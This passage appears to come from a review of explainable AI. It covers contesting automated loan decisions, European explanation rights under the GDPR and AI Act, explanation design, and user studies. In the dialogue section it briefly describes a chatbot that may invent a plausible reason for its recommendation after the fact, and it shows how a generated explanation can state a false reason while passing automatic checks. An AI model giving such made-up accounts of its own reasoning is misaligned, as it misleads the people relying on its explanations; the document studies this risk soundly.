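The applicant wants the bank to justify a rule and to overturn her refusal. Huang and Grote distinguish justification, which concerns whether it is defensible to use a model on everyone it might affect, from recourse and contesting, which concern a future and a past decision about one person, respectively. They divide justification into an epistemic part, mainly whether the model is reliable, and a moral part, which includes fairness and legitimacy.

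This separation affects who carries the burden of proof. Developers and the institutions that use a model must show that it is reliable. A bank, for example, has to show that years at an address are a good predictor, and the applicant does not have to prove otherwise. Most applicants lack the statistical training to check a model's reliability themselves, but they are entitled to assurance that competent people have done so. Someone who contests a decision, however, has to find the error in it.

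Huang and Grote also distinguish two standards of evidence for contesting a decision. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious possibility of error, which justifies a review. It meets the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. They use the triggering standard in their definition of contestability. This is sensible because an outsider who has seen one letter can rarely prove a mistake, but she may be able to show that someone with access to the records should look for one.

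The separation becomes awkward when a person objects to the rule itself. If the bank cannot justify counting years at an address, the applicant has a good argument against her refusal, and so does everyone else whom the rule kept below the pass mark. Schmude and colleagues' participants thought collective challenges, such as class actions, were better suited to such problems. A group of tenants could compare their results and ask for a change of policy, whereas the bank might settle a single complaint by making an exception. Schmude and colleagues also give mediation and ombudspersons as examples of channels outside the courts.

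### Four levels of contestability

Freiesleben and colleagues specify more exactly what a challenge has to show. They assume that a bank wants to lend to people who will repay. Since it cannot see the future, it lends to anyone whose chance of repayment is above a threshold, say 80%. This gives three decisions to compare. The first matches whether the applicant would in fact repay. The second is the decision warranted by the true chance of repayment for people with her true details. The third is the bank's actual decision, which uses a model's estimate of that chance and whatever details are in its file.

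The table sets out their four levels, from the strongest grounds for overturning a decision to the weakest.

| Level | What the applicant shows | Evidence that can support it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The bank misjudged whether she would repay | Facts the bank left out that would reverse its decision |
| Epistemic contestability | The bank misjudged what her details warrant | Errors in her file, or disagreement between equally good models |
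| Somewhere contestability | The bank would decide wrongly about her or someone similar | A counterfactual, or a rule that fixes the output, that conflicts with a sound intuition |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's estimate is wrong for her or someone similar | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound intuition |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that standard XAI explanations reach only the bottom two levels. Suppose the applicant learns from a counterfactual that someone just like her, except with three years at the same address, would get the loan. She thinks two people so similar should get the same decision. Even if she is right, this shows only that the bank would be wrong about one of them, and the mistake might be approving the other person.

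LIME gives weaker support. Suppose it indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise her estimated chance of repayment, when intuitively it should lower it. If that intuition is right, the model's estimate is wrong for her application or a similar one. But the refusal could still be right, because an estimate of 60% and a true chance of 70% both fall below an 80% threshold. Such intuitions may also be mistaken. For instance, a bank can properly treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently, because only the 18-year-old has the legal capacity to borrow.

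The argument holds when people can challenge an explanation only with intuitions, but it is too pessimistic when they know something about their own case. Huang and Grote describe a woman whose bank refuses her a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. If a counterfactual includes the limit and she calculates that she is already below it, she has found an error in the bank's data or calculation. They add that a bank would find data errors more easily by showing applicants their files, since the counterfactual an applicant receives may not mention the wrong entry.

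The evidence for the higher levels varies in strength. A wrong entry is the simplest case, because the bank can correct it and run the model again. Disagreement between models is harder to interpret. Suppose the bank trains 100 models on the same records by the same process, varying only choices such as the random starting point. All perform well, but 70 refuse the applicant and 30 approve her. Either 30 or 70 of the models are wrong about her, depending on which decision her details warrant, so a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong.

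Freiesleben and colleagues include such disagreement among the evidence that can warrant a reversal. In this example, the disagreement seems to meet only the triggering standard, because the refusal could still be right. Agreement would not prove much either, because if all 100 models learned from records of a recession, they could all be wrong in the same way.

An applicant can usually get closest to the top level by pointing to overlooked evidence. She might show the bank that her savings exceed the loan, or that she moved only because her landlord sold the flat. Huang and Grote describe a similar case in which a model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. This vegan has a blood disorder that tends to give him too much iron, so the pattern doesn't apply to him. He needs medical knowledge to see this, and many people with a good case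 will not know which of their circumstances is relevant.

Freiesleben and colleagues also argue mathematically for considering extra evidence, because giving an ideal predictor more information never increases its wrong decisions on average. If all mistakes count equally, this requires a decision threshold of 50%. Suppose 100 applicants each have an 85% chance of repaying. A bank with an 80% threshold lends to them all and makes about 15 bad loans. New evidence then shows that half have a 99% chance and half have a 71% chance. The bank now refuses the second half, about 35 of whom would have repaid, so it makes more mistakes in total but almost no bad loans. The extra evidence serves the bank's priorities, which may differ from the applicants'.

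All four levels take the bank's aims as given. If years at an address do not help predict repayment, the applicant's complaint fits the epistemic level. If they do help, but counting them is unfair to tenants, her complaint fits none of the levels in the table. Freiesleben and colleagues accept that people can contest decisions on ethical grounds, but leave those grounds out because fairness researchers already discuss them.

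### When an explanation can expose an unacceptable reason

Counterfactuals are more useful for some ethical challenges. Huang and Grote think a man could have enough grounds to demand that an employer revoke its decision if its system would have offered him an interview had he been white, with everything else the same. He doesn't have to show that race was the main factor, or that the system treats his whole group worse. It also doesn't matter if a smaller change, such as another year of experience, would have got him the interview too.

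But finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A system might reject a black woman even if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Testing each characteristic separately would miss this. With three characteristics that should make no difference, and one alternative for each, there are seven combinations of changes to test. With ten characteristics, there are 1,023. An employer that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose could give only true explanations and still hide the one that changes the decision.

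Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people test their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the law, the subject and the model. They would limit the number of tests because the answers can reveal private information or let someone reconstruct the model, much as a rival could work out the relative sizes of the bank's weights from its letters. Case workers also cost money, and Huang and Grote leave open how much an institution should have to spend.

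This helps the refused applicant only if she can identify a factor that should not count. A test can confirm that the bank would have approved her after two more years at her address, but she already knew that. To show that it is unacceptable for the decision to depend on her time at that address, she needs a standard from outside the model, such as a law against discrimination, or evidence that the rule serves no legitimate purpose.

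### What European law requires

Under Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company cannot necessarily avoid this right by buying a score from somebody else. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in 2023 that credit scoring is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract.

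In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU explained what counts as meaningful information. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The assessment company told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally, and gave her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court asked how much more the company had to tell her and whether trade secrets limited her rights.

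The CJEU ruled that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must let her see which of her data the company used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation, might be enough.

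If a company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. So the bank could not withhold its whole explanation from the refused applicant just by calling the weights confidential.

According to the court, the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people express their view of an automated decision and challenge it effectively. But the explanation the court requires is still largely descriptive. The bank could comply by explaining clearly that it added 1 point for each year at an address and that two more years would have been enough. The court does not say the bank must also show that the rule is fair. Freiesleben and colleagues read the GDPR more broadly and think people arguably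 have a right to test alternative inputs and to learn how much equally good models disagree. The ruling allows for alternative inputs but does not mention disagreement between models.

Justification becomes relevant later, when the applicant uses her other rights. Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives her the right to obtain human intervention and to contest the decision. If she argues that how long she has lived at an address should not count, a person at the bank has to consider her argument, and repeating the formula would not address it.

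Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, adds a right for decisions in which a person uses an AI system's output. People can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The decision must affect them significantly, in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article covers most of the high-risk uses on the Act's list, including assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025). Recital 171, reproduced by Springlex (2024), says that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and that Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right. The applicant would therefore rely on the GDPR if the formula alone refused her, but she might be able to use Article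 86 if the officer refused her after looking at her score.

Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date, although many rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amending regulation took effect on 27 July and, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems used in fields such as employment and essential services. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that the amendments do not change the dates of obligations they don't address.

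Lawyers could still dispute this. The article that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a bank might argue that none of its systems is legally high-risk yet. But Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which weakens that argument. Under the amended transitional rule in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, the Act generally doesn't cover high-risk systems already in use when Chapter III starts to apply, unless they later change significantly. A bank that doesn't significantly change its existing model might therefore never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR.

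### Who answers when the model cannot?

Both laws place the duty on an organisation. The GDPR assigns it to the controller, which decides how and why to process the data, and Article 86 assigns it to the deployer. When the bank uses its own formula, it is both controller and deployer. If the model doesn't contain a reason, the bank cannot refer the applicant to the model for one.

A bank that buys its model needs the supplier's help to explain its decisions. Hummel, Stenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation*, explain that the AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to make them clear enough for deployers to interpret the outputs. This requirement is in the postponed part of the Act, so on the reading that Article 86 already applies, a bank could have to give applicants explanations for 16 months before its supplier has to make the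 system interpretable. Hummel and colleagues also point out that the Act contains little about the people who actually use a system. The loan officer may have to answer the applicant without any specific right to the information that would help him.

Inside the bank, the staff who chose the inputs should explain why they counted years at an address, and the manager should explain the pass mark. Whoever tested the formula should give evidence that the rule predicts repayment. Someone also needs the authority to reverse the refusal if these answers aren't good enough.

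The bank should record its reasons when it adopts the rule. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) describes how US courts judge a government agency's action on the grounds that the agency gave at the time. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but not add new ones. That legal requirement does not bind a private bank in Europe, but the idea behind it is useful. If the bank decides after a complaint that frequent movers are expensive to trace, this might justify keeping the rule, but it does not explain why the bank adopted the rule. The applicant should be able to tell the difference.

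A duty to give reasons does not guarantee useful ones. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had submitted under another EU law, which requires them to explain why they restricted content or accounts. Eighteen of the statements contained no free-text explanation of why the item broke the rule, or 24 on a stricter reading. The sample is small, and a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding. Brandes also found that a false record can pass every automatic completeness check, so someone has to compare the record with what happened.

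If nobody at the bank can say why years at an address should count, analysing the formula will not supply the reason. Freiesleben and colleagues suggest that when an organisation cannot give people enough support to contest its decisions, it may be wrong to automate those decisions at all. Less drastically, the bank could drop the rule for a trial period, lower the pass mark to 3 and see whether more of its borrowers fail to repay.

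## How can designers decide which explanation each person gets?

In question-driven design, designers first ask people what they want to understand about a system, then look for information that would answer them. Whoever designs the bank's letters can find out this way, in advance, that applicants want to know why years at an address should count. Liao and Varshney describe a version in which designers and data scientists choose the explanation methods together, then build and test the result in several rounds. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that practitioners often start instead with a method that is easy to implement.

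### The XAI question bank

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, compiled an influential list of questions for this purpose, the XAI question bank. They wrote down the questions that each existing explanation method could answer and added questions about data, performance and outputs. They then interviewed 20 design practitioners at IBM, where the researchers also worked. The practitioners listed questions that users ask and went through the prepared questions on cards.

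The table applies the question bank's nine categories to the loan. The last column combines the original mapping from questions to methods with a later one by Liao and Varshney.

| Category | Example from the loan | Suggested ways to answer |
|---|---|---|
| How | How does the bank score people in general? | Feature weights, rules or a decision tree that imitates the model |
| Why | Why did she score 4? | Feature importance, a rule her case fits, or similar cases |
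| Why not | Why did the bank not approve her? | The features that would change the decision, or typical approved cases |
| How to be that | What would get her approval? | The smallest sufficient change, such as an income of 40,000 |
| How to still be this | How much could she earn and still get a refusal? | A range that guarantees the same result, here anything under 40,000 |
| What if | What if she missed a second payment? | The output for the changed input, here a score of 1 |
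| Performance | How often do people who pass fail to repay? | Error rates, uncertainty and known limitations |
| Data | Whose records did the bank learn from? | The source, size and gaps of the training data |
| Output | What should the officer do with a score of 4? | Guidance on what the score means and how to use it |

The last three rows call mainly for test results and documentation. Liao and Varshney suggest model cards, which are short standard documents about a model's performance, proper uses and limits.

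Liao and colleagues collected 170 user questions from the interviews. Of these, 124 fitted the prepared categories and 22 concerned only particular products. Among the other 24, they found five further kinds of question, such as how a system would change and what its technical terms meant. The match with the prepared categories may be overstated, because some of the questions came up after the practitioners had seen the cards. The bank is also second-hand, since the practitioners were reporting what users ask, and it comes from a single company.

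The practitioners often ranked questions about a particular output at the top and questions about performance at the bottom. The low ranking for performance surprised the researchers and seems to conflict with the interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, whose participants wanted to know how systems fail. But the practitioners mostly objected to bare percentages. They thought users needed to know whether a system was good enough for a particular task, which a figure such as "67% confidence" does not show.

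People also need different explanations at different times. They tend to ask about a system's data and outputs when they start using it, and to ask why it produced a particular result when that result surprises them. The loan officer might therefore need a general introduction in his first week and explanations of individual scores after that.

### What the mapping leaves out of "why"

Liao and colleagues map feature importance to "why" questions. A designer who followed this mapping could tell the refused applicant only how much each feature contributed to her score. That would address the causal sense of her question but not the senses concerned with contrast, training history, purpose or justification.

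Some of the practitioners had already run into this problem. One worked on a tool that predicted which clothes would sell. LIME could show that a pair of jeans would not sell because it was boot cut, but she wanted to know whether a skinny cut would have done better. Another worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users needed to know the reason for a delay to decide what to do next. They could do nothing about bad weather, but a quick phone call might fix a smaller problem. A feature attribution might rank the delivery region as the most important factor without showing which kind of problem was causing the delay.

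The question bank handles the clothing example with its separate categories for "why not" and "what if". It has no method for explaining why a system uses a certain feature at all, a question that came up in the interviews and that the applicant is asking about years at her address. Liao and colleagues call their mapping "perhaps over-simplified" and invite others to refine it. Designers could easily do so by establishing which sense of "why" a person means before looking up a method. If the person wants a justification, the designer should send the question to the staff who chose the inputs.

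### What end-users added

Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users*, tested the question bank with people using an AI system. Twelve art historians each spent about 25 minutes searching museum collections with an image-retrieval tool for their own research, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers did not prompt them to ask for explanations. Three researchers then compared the transcripts with the bank's 49 questions, discussed every disagreement, and added 11 missing questions.

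Several of the new questions concern the user interface, such as what a button does or whether the tool accepts the user's own pictures. Others concern where the results come from, how many there are, and why the tool shows some before the user has searched for anything. The participants also wanted to know whether the system was learning from them and how updates had affected it. They frequently asked who was responsible for the system, a question no one can answer by analyzing a model.

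Sipos and colleagues count "What does this button do?" as a need for explanation, though one might call it a usability question. They argue that a need still counts when XAI researchers have no method for meeting it. This is sensible for a designer, since someone who misunderstands a control will also misunderstand the result. If the loan officer mistakenly thinks the income field is for monthly pay, a perfect explanation of the formula won't help him.

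The researchers also had trouble telling some of the original questions apart, often matching the same remark to both "How does the system make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?". They therefore wrote definitions for all the questions and recommend that design teams agree on their own definitions before using the bank. The questions they added come from one profession and one search tool, so those about where a painting hangs, for example, may matter little elsewhere.

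None of the nine categories clearly covers the applicant's own file, since the "data" category concerns the records used in training. This gap matters because her best chance of overturning the refusal may be to learn who reported the missed payment. The gap may exist because nobody in either study was the subject of a decision.

### Whom the technical standards name

Designers can also consult technical standards to check whether they have forgotten anyone. ISO/IEC (2025), a partnership of two international standards bodies, published a technical specification on explainability, TS 6254, in September 2025. Its introduction gives example purposes for four groups:

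- Developers want to find and fix faults, making the system safer and more reliable.
- Users want to decide how much to rely on the system, partly by finding possible sources of bias.
- Service providers want to demonstrate that they comply with the law.
- Policy makers want to understand what explanation methods can and can't do, so that they can write better policy.

The chapter on stakeholders' objectives has a longer list, which adds platform providers, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, regulators and "AI subjects", the people a system affects. This last group includes the applicant, who is missing from the examples in the specification's introduction.

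In a draft from March 2025, ISO/IEC distinguished a rationale, which identifies what affected the system's decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, whether or not the system used it. Suppose a bank's policy is to refuse anyone who has missed a payment, and its language model refuses such an applicant because of her surname. Her missed payment would be a justification in the draft's sense, although it played no part in the refusal. Under the draft, either kind of statement is an explanation once someone has expressed it understandably. A designer who adopts these definitions should label which kind each reader is getting. A justification in this sense also does not show that the decision is acceptable, since the policy itself might be unfair.

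Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) also distinguish between audiences in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They name system builders, who may want to debug a model or evaluate its training data, and regulators, who may ask whether it meets legal requirements. They also expect policy makers and end users to have needs of their own. Their principles are that a system should supply explanations, that the intended readers should understand them, that the explanations should be accurate, and that the system should operate only within its limits. They add that a system may count as more explainable if it can generate more than one type of explanation.

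NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework the agency is now revising, recommends fitting descriptions to a person's role, knowledge and skill. It names people who operate or oversee a system as well as its users, and links transparency to redress for people harmed by incorrect outputs. It also says that transparency can answer "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why". These labels won't help a designer much with the applicant, because NIST does not separate what caused a decision from what would justify it.

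### Four people and one loan

The table shows the loan example for four people. The fourth column lists what no explanation algorithm can supply, and who or what supplies it.

| Person and purpose | Question | What an algorithm can supply | What no algorithm can supply, and its source | Form | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, to repair a fault | Why did the system approve someone who should have scored 4? | The intermediate values, with −2 stored as 0 | How the system should treat negative numbers (the bank's specification) | A full trace of the steps | After the repair, new cases get correct scores |
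| Loan officer, to decide how far to rely on a score | Is this score reliable for someone who has just moved? | The contributions to the score, which may reveal a typing error | How recent movers with this score have repaid (the bank's loan records) | Two lines on his screen, with more on request | He queries more of the wrong scores and no more of the right ones |
| Applicant, to contest the refusal | Did the bank make a mistake about me? | The result without the missed payment, a score of 7 | The date and source of the entry (her file and the phone company), and a defence of the rule (the staff who chose it) | A letter and a named person to contact | People given a file with a planted error find it and get it corrected |
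| Auditor, to check the system against the law | Does the formula disadvantage a protected group? | The results of changing inputs singly and together | Past decisions and old versions of the formula (the archive), and what counts as unlawful (the law) | Searchable records and a way to rerun cases | The auditor finds an unlawful rule planted in a test system |

An algorithm can't fill in the columns for purpose and question either. The designer has to learn them from the people concerned, whose first answers may be incomplete. If the officer asks how the formula works, the designer can ask what he would do differently once he knew.

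The tests measure what people can do with an explanation, not whether they like it. They also differ enough that one result can't replace another. If the auditor found a bad rule, the bank still wouldn't know whether applicants could check their files.

Someone at the bank also needs to keep each entry in the fourth column up to date. One designer told Liao and colleagues that users are often unsure about the "huge wrapper" around a model, such as how its output fits into their other tools and processes. If nobody maintains the repayment record, the officer's screen will show only the contributions, and he may take these as evidence that the score is reliable.

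### Layers, dialogue and rewriting

The bank can use one layered explanation instead of building four separate explanation systems. A layered explanation starts with a short statement and gives more detail when the reader asks. Liao and Varshney call this progressive disclosure. The applicant's letter might begin, "You scored 4 and needed 6. Without the missed payment in our records, you would have scored 7." Further layers could give the other changes that would have been enough, then the formula, then the bank's repayment records.

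Layered explanations suit people with little time. One practitioner told Liao and colleagues that doctors cared most about not having their workflow interrupted. But many readers will stop at the first layer, so it must not mislead on its own. It should also give the source of the missed-payment entry, since an applicant who doesn't suspect a mistake has no reason to look for the source further down.

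A dialogue lets the reader choose what comes next. In 2021, Phillips and colleagues knew of no system that let a person and a machine question each other about an explanation. Chatbots have since made such exchanges ordinary. Mathur and Desai argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* (2026) that researchers should now study timing, tone and follow-up questions as part of an explanation. In one of their illustrative scenarios, a health app warns a 72-year-old woman about a pattern in her symptoms. She asks why it warned her and gets a block of figures, including an average blood pressure of 142/91. The figures are accurate, but they confuse her and she never mentions them to her doctor. A better-designed app might have started with one plain sentence and checked that she understood it.

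Their scenarios illustrate the argument but do not test it. Another scenario shows a danger of dialogue. A traveller asks a chatbot why it recommended a destination, and the chatbot replies that he mentioned a child and a liking for the outdoors. He did, but he can't tell whether either remark affected the recommendation or whether the chatbot made up a plausible reason afterwards. A designer could find out by deleting those remarks and rerunning the conversation.

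A more cautious kind of dialogue uses answers that other methods have already computed. Sipos and colleagues describe a conversational agent from 2022 whose makers added many paraphrases to the question bank and looked for an XAI method to answer each question. If the bank used such an agent, "What if I earned more?" and "Would a better job help?" could both trigger the same search for a sufficient income. The agent would be less flexible than a free conversation, but the income figure would come from the formula.

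### How PONTE writes for different readers

Language models can also rewrite one set of technical results for different people. *PONTE* (Vineis, Silvestri and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does this and checks the text before anyone reads it. The system uses the language model only to write the text. The paper cites research in which language models asked to produce minimal counterfactuals often changed the input too much, or made changes that failed to alter the prediction.

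The process begins with a prediction. SHAP estimates the contributions, and a program called DiCE searches for counterfactuals. A language model then turns these results into prose according to four settings between 0 and 1:

- technicality, or how much specialist language and data to use
- verbosity, or how long and flowing the text should be
- depth, or how far to explain interactions between factors
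- actionability, or how much to advise on getting a different result

The settings start from a typical reader, such as a loan applicant or a bank officer, and change with feedback. Another language model turns each comment into an adjustment between −1 and 1 for each setting, and PONTE applies a fifth of it:

new setting = old setting + 0.2 × adjustment

If the technicality setting is 0.5 and a reader complains strongly about jargon, an adjustment of −1 lowers it to 0.3. PONTE keeps every setting between 0 and 1.

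Each draft has to pass three checks. The writing model must tag the numbers it uses so a program can compare them with the technical results. The text must mention every input that the counterfactual changes. Finally, a language model scores the style against the reader's settings. If a draft fails, PONTE sends back the reasons and tries again, up to ten times. It can also retrieve approved documents to support background claims.

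Vineis and colleagues compared PONTE with a single unchecked draft on predictions of diabetes and loan default. The table gives the percentage of texts that passed each check, first for the single draft and then for PONTE.

| Task and writing model | Numbers match | Changed inputs mentioned | Style fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, Kimi-k2.5 | 99 → 100 | 80 → 99 | 96 → 99 |
| Diabetes, GPT-OSS-20b | 97 → 100 | 95 → 97 | 39 → 94 |
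| Loans, Kimi-k2.5 | 99 → 100 | 88 → 98 | 97 → 99 |
| Loans, GPT-OSS-20b | 96 → 100 | 91 → 98 | 86 → 99 |

Successful runs took fewer than two steps on average, and between 1% and 5% of runs never passed every check. The improvement is useful, especially for the weaker results. But PONTE rejects drafts that fail these checks, so high pass rates are close to guaranteed and don't show that the texts are faithful in a wider sense.

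Suppose PONTE told the refused applicant that she earned 30,000 and needed 40,000, "because the bank refuses anyone with a missed payment". The reason is false, since an income of 40,000 would have got her the loan despite the missed payment, but the check on numbers would not catch this because both numbers are right. If the counterfactual changes only her income, the text can also pass the completeness check without mentioning the missed payment, which is the one thing she might be able to dispute. And if SHAP's estimates are wrong, PONTE will reproduce the errors. Vineis and colleagues state that they assume a reliable explainer.

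They also ran two small studies with people. In the first, three evaluators played assigned readers and gave feedback until the text suited them. This succeeded in 75% of the diabetes runs and all the loan runs, and the successful runs took about two rounds. In the second, 17 other people rated the style of texts while imagining themselves as patients, clinicians, loan applicants or bank officers. Their ratings agreed well with the intended settings (0.75 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect), and agreed better on technicality (0.86) than on depth (0.69). Nine of the 17 had a background in computer science, and the four from economics or finance were less satisfied.

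PONTE mostly adapts how a text reads. The applicant's and the officer's versions start from the same contributions and counterfactuals, so neither setting can add the repayment record that the officer needs. The bank would still have to decide what information to put into the system, using the questions in the four-person table.

### When versions disagree

The more versions of an explanation the bank produces, the more easily they can conflict. The applicant might read in her letter that her income added 6 points, while the officer sees on screen that it took away 2. Both figures are correct because they are measured from different baselines, but if she and the officer discuss the refusal, each may think the other has the wrong file. The bank could avoid this by using the same baseline in every version or by naming the baseline beside each figure.

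Other conflicts involve real errors. A language model might write "just under 40,000" instead of 40,000 for a reader who dislikes precise figures. If the applicant then raised her income to 38,000, she would score 5.6 and be refused again. A checker that tolerates small differences can miss such errors near the pass mark, where they matter most.

Vineis and colleagues check each text against the technical results, but do not report comparing the versions written for different readers. The bank could store one record for each decision, containing the inputs and their sources, the version of the formula, the contributions and the counterfactuals, and base every explanation on that record. Software or a member of staff could then split each explanation into separate claims and match them to entries in the record. If a claim had no entry, such as "the bank refuses anyone with a missed payment",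 the bank would need to find evidence for it or remove it.

A text can be accurate but give the wrong impression, and matching claims won't reveal this. To check for it, the bank could show each version to different people and ask them all the same questions, such as whether an income of 35,000 would have been enough. "No" and "it doesn't say" are both acceptable answers. If people who read the applicant's letter answer yes and people who read the officer's summary answer no, the letter needs rewriting, even if every sentence in it is true.

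The bank also has to check the texts against the model by rerunning the counterfactuals they contain. This matters most after an update. Suppose the bank reduces the penalty for a missed payment from 3 points to 2. Someone with the applicant's record would now need 35,000, so a letter template that still says 40,000 would be wrong for new applicants. The stored explanation of her refusal should keep the old figure.

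## Do explanations fitted to people's purposes help them?

Suppose the bank wants to know whether its letter to the refused applicant works. It could ask her whether she likes the letter or feels that she understands the refusal. It could test whether she can predict the formula's result, for instance by asking what she would have scored on an income of 35,000 (7 − 3 + 1 = 5, another refusal). Or it could check whether the letter helps her act more successfully, perhaps by noticing that the missed payment was somebody else's.

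Paterakis and colleagues cite a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results across trust, usability, understanding and how well people perform with an AI system's help. Some of these results may conflict only because an explanation can improve one outcome and leave another unchanged. Researchers often measure one of these four outcomes and draw conclusions about another.

### Liking an explanation and feeling that one understands

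Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared informative explanations with empty ones. They asked 189 people in the United States to choose the best age for fictional people to start claiming Social Security, the US public pension. Participants practised on ten cases and saw the right answer after each. A third got no explanation. Another third got a "placebic" explanation, which sounds like a reason but adds nothing, for example that claiming at 70 brings this person the most money in the long run. The rest got an explanation they could use, for example that a person who will live long should claim later because waiting raises the monthly payment. Everyone then did ten more cases without help.

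The informed group missed the best age by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for the group with empty explanations and 2.87 for the group with none. The informed group's advantage was statistically significant over the group with empty explanations but not quite significant over the group with none (p = 0.07), though it earned significantly larger bonuses for accuracy than either. People were equally satisfied with the program whether its explanations were informative or empty, so a bank that asked applicants only whether they were happy with its letters could not tell from their answers whether the letters were useful.

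Some ratings were more informative. Participants who thought the practice had prepared them well tended to make smaller errors on the test (the correlation between rating and error was −0.39). But they were rating their own progress, which depended on more than the explanations.

People's sense that they understand is also fairly easy to increase. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people seven charts produced by methods such as SHAP and LIME, for tasks that included credit risk and faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once on its own and once with a text by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol, in an order that varied between participants. With the texts, average agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01. Both effects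 were moderate (0.47 and 0.39 standard deviations of the individual changes). People who rarely used explainable AI tools gained the most.

Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants had understood the charts correctly. They also prompted GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote the explanatory texts, to include any relevant improvements in accuracy. The text about circuit boards ended with the statement that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This gave readers a reason to trust the system more without helping them understand how it works. Statistically, the rise in felt understanding accounted for nearly all of the rise in trust, but this doesn't show that one caused the other. All participants also read the same texts, written for lay users, engineers and decision-makers together, so the experiment did not test tailoring.

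### Predicting what a system will do

People who understand a system should be able to predict what it will do in a new case. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, applied this test to language models' explanations of their own answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

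The 28 participants predicted 61.4% of the answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. The gain in accuracy is about 15 answers in 700, which could easily be chance, and practice may have contributed because participants made the predictions with explanations second. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people predict a model, but their results are better evidence that explanations make people surer of their predictions. The results may differ for models newer than GPT-4.

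The participants' notes suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a rule that GPT-4 also applied to the second question, but could mislead when it contained a plausible detail that made no difference to the answer. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. With explanations, the weaker model's accuracy improved by about 30 percentage points and the stronger one's by about 15, far more than the 2 points people gained. On the questions people answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. Developers who use language models as stand-ins for readers could therefore greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps people.

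The form of an explanation may matter too. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares point counterfactuals, such as "you would have got the loan on an income of 40,000", with interval counterfactuals, such as "you would have got the loan on any income from 40,000 upwards". Only the interval version significantly improved people's understanding of the model over a group without explanations and significantly increased the trust they showed in their behaviour. These results fit the idea that people need a rule and not just one example. They don't prove that intervals are better than points, since one version can pass a significance test and the other narrowly miss it.

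### Making better decisions

Predicting a system better doesn't automatically lead to better decisions. Suppose the bank gives its loan officer a system that makes the right recommendation for 80 of every 100 applicants. If he always follows it, he gets 80 right. To do better, he has to overrule more wrong recommendations than right ones. An explanation that makes him follow the system more often helps only if it does so mainly when the system is right.

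*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) reports a related experiment in which 288 people each approved or refused eight loan requests with no AI, with AI alone, or with AI and one of four kinds of explanation. Feature attributions did not make decisions more accurate than the other forms of AI help did. Participants found counterfactual explanations harder to understand, but with them they relied on the AI more and found the task less taxing, particularly when the AI was right. If a bank let its loan officers choose the explanation they found clearest, they might therefore pass over one that would make their work easier.

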